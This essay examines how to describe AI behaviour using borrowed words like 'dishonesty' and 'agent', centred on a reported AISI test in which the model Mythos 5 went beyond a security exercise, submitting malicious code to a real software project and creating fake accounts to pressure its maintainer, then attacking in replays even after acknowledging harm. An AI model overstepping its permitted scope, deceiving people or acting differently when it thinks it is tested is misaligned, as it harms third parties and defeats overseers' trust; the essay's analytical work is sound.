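In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several of them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network as a security exercise. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The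 attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026).

If an employee had done this, her manager would conclude that she knew she was misleading someone, that she might do it again, and that her other work needed checking. Some of these conclusions may hold for Mythos 5, and a good description would help people tell which ones do.

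### Marks, technical terms and new words

A writer could put "dishonesty" in inverted commas to show that the word doesn't fully apply. But readers wouldn't know which part of its meaning doesn't apply, and some would think that nothing really dishonest happened. A compound such as "e-dishonesty", modelled on "e-trust", avoids that misunderstanding, but it sounds like ordinary dishonesty carried out online, just as e-mail is mail sent by computer.

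Purely technical language has the opposite fault of leaving out too much. "The model produced text that caused a program to create several accounts" is true and implies nothing false, but it would also be true if the model had been testing a sign-up page. The maintainer most needs to know that the accounts posed as different people and that this was meant to get the code accepted, and the sentence omits both facts.

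New terms, such as Barandiaran and Almendros's "language automaton" or Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs", carry fewer misleading associations but also fewer helpful ones, so someone has to explain them in older words, whose meanings may not be settled either. For example, Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. According to Facal, Barandiaran suggested at a symposium in May 2026 that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. These descriptions are opposites, though both men had language models in mind and would probably agree about most of what these models do. They differ because Floridi thinks intelligence requires understanding, while Barandiaran thinks an agent must maintain itself.

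### A narrower meaning for "agent"

Bent would rather restrict the old word. At one recent AI conference, the "agents" in one paper were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in another they were programs that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Under Bent's proposal, a system has to meet three requirements before anyone calls it an agent:

- It changes its environment in lasting ways that others can observe.
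- It pursues goals through several planned steps and adapts them to circumstances.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and old-fashioned expert systems fail Bent's initial test. Bent rates the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions, and the resulting ratings are much like the agency profiles described earlier. Bent calls what they measure "agenticness", to avoid making any claim about agency in the philosophical sense.

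This distinction would spare readers some confusion, since a program that only answers questions would no longer share a name with one that edits files. But it may not be easy to apply. Bent's second requirement excludes systems that merely optimise, yet a standard robot vacuum cleaner meets it, apparently because it navigates and goes back to recharge. The new noun also resembles two that policy writers already use, and few listeners will tell the three apart. "Agenticity" means how well a system can pursue complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" means how far it has authority to represent its user.

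Bent answers several objections, including that a stricter definition could shut out valuable research and that nobody could enforce it. Bent replies to the second that researchers can adopt the framework as they find it useful. A more serious difficulty is that Mythos 5 easily meets all three requirements. A narrower definition excludes things that don't belong in the category, but partial fit causes trouble when people draw further conclusions from the name about things that do belong. Bent's most useful proposal for this problem is the modest one that authors should say which dimensions they mean and how much of each a system has.

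### Describing a model as playing a role

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character lies or is afraid, in the ordinary sense of those words, without saying the same of the model.

They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A language model may say that it has thought of an object when it has settled on nothing. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, and then has the model generate that last reply again, it may name a different object, which fits all the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues infer that the model keeps many possibilities open and narrows them as the conversation continues. They say the same of characters.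 (A model that writes private reasoning before it replies can now note down an object and stick to it, if the harness keeps the note.)

The role-play description suggests that Mythos 5 was playing an attacker in a security exercise during the July test, a part it could have learned from any number of texts. That would explain why it took on false identities so readily. But "role play" also misleadingly implies that the behavior is harmless, because an actor who plays a thief doesn't normally steal anything. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

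Another difficulty with comparing a model to an actor is that an actor has aims apart from her role. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any, which leaves a role with nobody playing it. Later work also challenges their view. Beckmann and Butlin, for example, argue that characters have a real basis inside the model. If the same character appears in nearly every conversation and its traits predict what the model will do, the difference between a role and a personality becomes hard to state, as it would for an actor who had played one part since childhood, on stage and off.

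The description still seems right when a sentence or two of instruction changes the character, but it is much less helpful for a tendency that persists whatever the instructions are.

### Van Lier's four strategies

van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, keeps the word "agent" and recommends studying it in four ways at once. Her examples come from scientific research, including laboratories where an algorithm plans experiments and a robot performs them, sometimes for weeks without human help. She takes three of the strategies from the philosopher Matti Sarkia and adds one.

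In Gricean modelling, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, the researcher imagines a basic creature and adds one ability at a time, but only if the creature needs it and would show it in its behaviour. Van Lier applies this to scientists with a ladder of four levels. The lowest, "juvenile" scientist knows nothing and explores without a plan to learn how its surroundings work. The next forms hypotheses alone, the third compares its work with other people's, and the fourth makes contributions that other scientists accept. She placed most systems of the time between the two lowest levels. Language models fit the ladder badly, because they start with a vast amount of other people's work and may never have made an observation of their own. The order of the levels comes from human careers, so the ladder is useful here mainly for showing where machines depart from it.

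Analogical modelling compares an artificial agent with something more familiar. Van Lier suggests comparisons with a human scientist, a laboratory instrument, and a state or corporation. A microscope is indispensable for studying microorganisms, yet nobody calls it an agent, so researchers who compare an AI system with a microscope have to say what the system does that a microscope doesn't.

Theoretical modelling starts from general conditions that any agent should meet, whatever it is made of. Van Lier applies List and Pettit's conditions of representation, goals and action, and finds that the planning algorithm and the robot together meet them, but the algorithm alone does not because it can't carry out an experiment.

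Unlike the first three strategies, which are about agents, the fourth, conceptual modelling, is about the word "agent". Van Lier adapts it from a method that Arianna Betti and Hein van den Berg developed for tracing ideas through large collections of texts. It separates a concept's core, which stays the same across uses, from its margins, which vary. As a rough example, she gives "artificial agent" the core "constructed, and able to act for itself". Political theorists who apply the term to a state use "constructed" to mean that the agent emerges from people working together, while engineers who apply it to a program mean that somebody built it.

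Her procedure has four steps:

1. Take a definition from a research paper. Van Lier uses one by Ried and colleagues (2019), whose agents act on their environment and make their own decisions, in the sense that nobody programmed their responses in advance.
2. Rewrite it as a set of conditions and mark the words that other authors might understand differently, such as "decisions" and "flexible".
3. With the help of computer scientists, search a large body of papers for uses that match the core.
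4. Read the results closely, revise the conditions and search again.

She suggests this search but did not run it. Comparing her example with a definition that Bent quotes shows what it might find. In her example, Ried and colleagues' agents develop their own patterns of response. The software company LangChain defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which part of the program runs next. A program that asks a language model which of two departments should receive an email would arguably meet LangChain's definition. It would not meet Ried and colleagues', because it develops no new responses. Both definitions involve deciding, but a reader who moved from one to the other would have no warning that the meaning of "deciding" had changed.

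The strategy records what researchers mean, which may differ from what their readers infer. Van Lier suggests adding questionnaires for researchers, and one could send similar ones to customers. One of her reasons for keeping the word "agent" is that it shows what researchers are trying to build, even if they haven't built it yet. I am less persuaded by this reason, because readers can't tell from the word alone whether a system is already an agent or researchers only hope to make it one.

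### Hesse's three heads

Van Lier's analogies lead researchers to ask how two things are alike and how they differ. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse also considered what isn't yet known about a comparison. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), she discusses physicists who treat a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as billiard balls do, and these known likenesses are the positive analogy. Billiard balls are also red or white, and molecules aren't, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that physicists can't yet place in either group. Hesse thought it the most valuable for research, because it suggests what to test next.

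Fossa asks speakers to make clear how far a borrowed word applies, which they can do only if they know. When they don't know, Hesse's scheme lets them use the word while admitting that part of its meaning may or may not apply.

The positive analogy for "dishonesty" in the July case is substantial. The accounts gave the maintainer a false impression of how many people supported the change, and this was not an accident, because it served the task. People who deal with such a system should therefore check its submissions and who is behind any support for them, as they would with a dishonest person.

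The negative analogy includes what happens afterwards. A dishonest employee has to remember her story and keep it consistent when someone questions her next week, whereas the run that created the accounts ended, and other instances of Mythos 5 have no memory of it unless someone shows them the record. Employees also usually lie for something they want outside the task, such as money or keeping their job, and nothing in the case suggests the model stood to gain in that way.

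The charge of dishonesty depends largely on whether Mythos 5 believed the people it was targeting were real, and the neutral analogy includes this point. During the test, the model called them "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. If a trainee detective lies to someone she believes is an actor hired for her training, and he turns out to be a passer-by, she has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but most people wouldn't call her dishonest. It was unknown whether the model would behave this way in other situations.

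### Replaying the scenario

Investigators could only ask the trainee what she had believed, and she would have a motive to give the convenient answer. But they could return Mythos 5 to the moment before the act and change what it knew. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI did this. AISI inserted up to sixteen pieces of information, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, into the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

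Adding evidence that an attack would hurt someone changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every replay, even with all sixteen additions. Adding a section that told it outright not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

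The trainee's excuse now looks weak, since the model attacked even when its record showed that the maintainer was real. If a person said "this would hurt him" and then did it, we could conclude that they knew and didn't care. But the model's answer and its attack came from separate continuations of the same record, and it may never have considered the question in the one where it attacked. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. For the other runs, "reckless" may describe the harm better than "dishonest", although the false identities were still deceptive.

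Järviniemi and colleagues use another borrowed term, "motivated reasoning", much as Fossa would wish. They put it in inverted commas and define it as reasoning that wrongly concludes that an approach is acceptable, instead of weighing the evidence properly. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers identified fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In a person, errors that all favour one conclusion suggest a wish for it to be true. The evidence here is a little weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real, so anyone arguing that he or she was real had good arguments available and less need of bad ones.

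Replays are limited because a model may notice that they are simulations. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it seemed to notice too often. They also built 100 new simulated scenarios and found similar attacks by other models, so the behaviour wasn't unique to one run or one company. But all 100 were security challenges, so the results don't show whether the same models would deceive a customer about a refund.

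### How developers describe their own systems

Anthropic publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, about the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee and then lists where the comparison fails. Claude isn't paid, can't resign as a person can, and hasn't consented as a person would. Anthropic says it uses the comparison to indicate a standard of conduct, not to justify that standard by a contract or a salary. It also asks Claude to work out what memory and continuity mean for something like itself, without assuming that the human answer applies. The document includes all three of Hesse's kinds of analogy, though it doesn't use her terms.

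The constitution is an unusual description because Anthropic also uses it in training. Training a model on a description of it as honest might make it at least partly honest, which describing a colleague as honest would not do. The constitution is therefore best read as a statement of what Anthropic is aiming for. In one passage, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and calls it prudent to act "as if the consequences may be real". In July, Mythos 5 did nearly the opposite of what this passage asks for.

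Anthropic has since tied one borrowed word, "awareness", to a measurement. It counts a model as showing "evaluation awareness" if the model internally treats a situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the required score in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% or less for three earlier models. This definition makes cases of awareness countable, but Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

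In the first version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec (May 2024), OpenAI also compared the assistant to a talented, high-integrity employee and put the assistant's personal "goals" in inverted commas. OpenAI didn't explain how the assistant differs from an employee, so readers had to work out for themselves what caution the inverted commas were meant to convey. In a 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant not to claim confidently that it is or isn't conscious, which keeps the question of consciousness in Hesse's third category.

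### Whether a shared vocabulary is possible

The May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO included a panel on finding a vocabulary that would help philosophers and engineers avoid anthropomorphic misunderstandings. According to Facal, the panelists didn't agree on one. The computer scientist Audrey Durand observed that researchers have long spoken of "training" models without implying that models learn as people do. She thought words like "wanting" and "deciding" had become more troublesome as the systems improved, and said she had no simple solution. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models are agents in any meaningful sense. Dominic Martin proposed a definition of agency with a lower threshold than people often assume.

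Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, recommended that disciplines translate between their vocabularies instead of adopting a common one. Each would keep its own terms and state how it defines and measures what they refer to. She thought this was feasible for agency, which researchers can break down into parts such as long-term planning and direct effects on the world. She thought it was much harder for consciousness, which has no widely accepted computational equivalent. Some participants suggested working with narrower ideas, such as whether a system has access to information about its own internal states.

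Two other speakers described how careful description can go wrong. Marion Korosec-Serfaty presented research suggesting that making a system more explainable can strengthen the impression that it reasons like a person. Alexis Morin-Martel worried about the opposite mistake, that people who learn to suspect they may not be talking to an agent could begin to treat real people as things to be managed or ignored. A campaign against human-like words for machines might add to that suspicion.

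Martin also advised starting from the practical question, which makes it easier to choose words in the July case. The maintainer has to decide whether to trust a contribution, and "dishonest" is accurate enough for that. An engineer who wants to retrain the model needs to know whether it ignored the harm or never considered it, and she can't learn that from the word "dishonest". AISI's security staff don't need the word, because a test network with no route to the internet protects outsiders whatever the model believes about them, and AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default.
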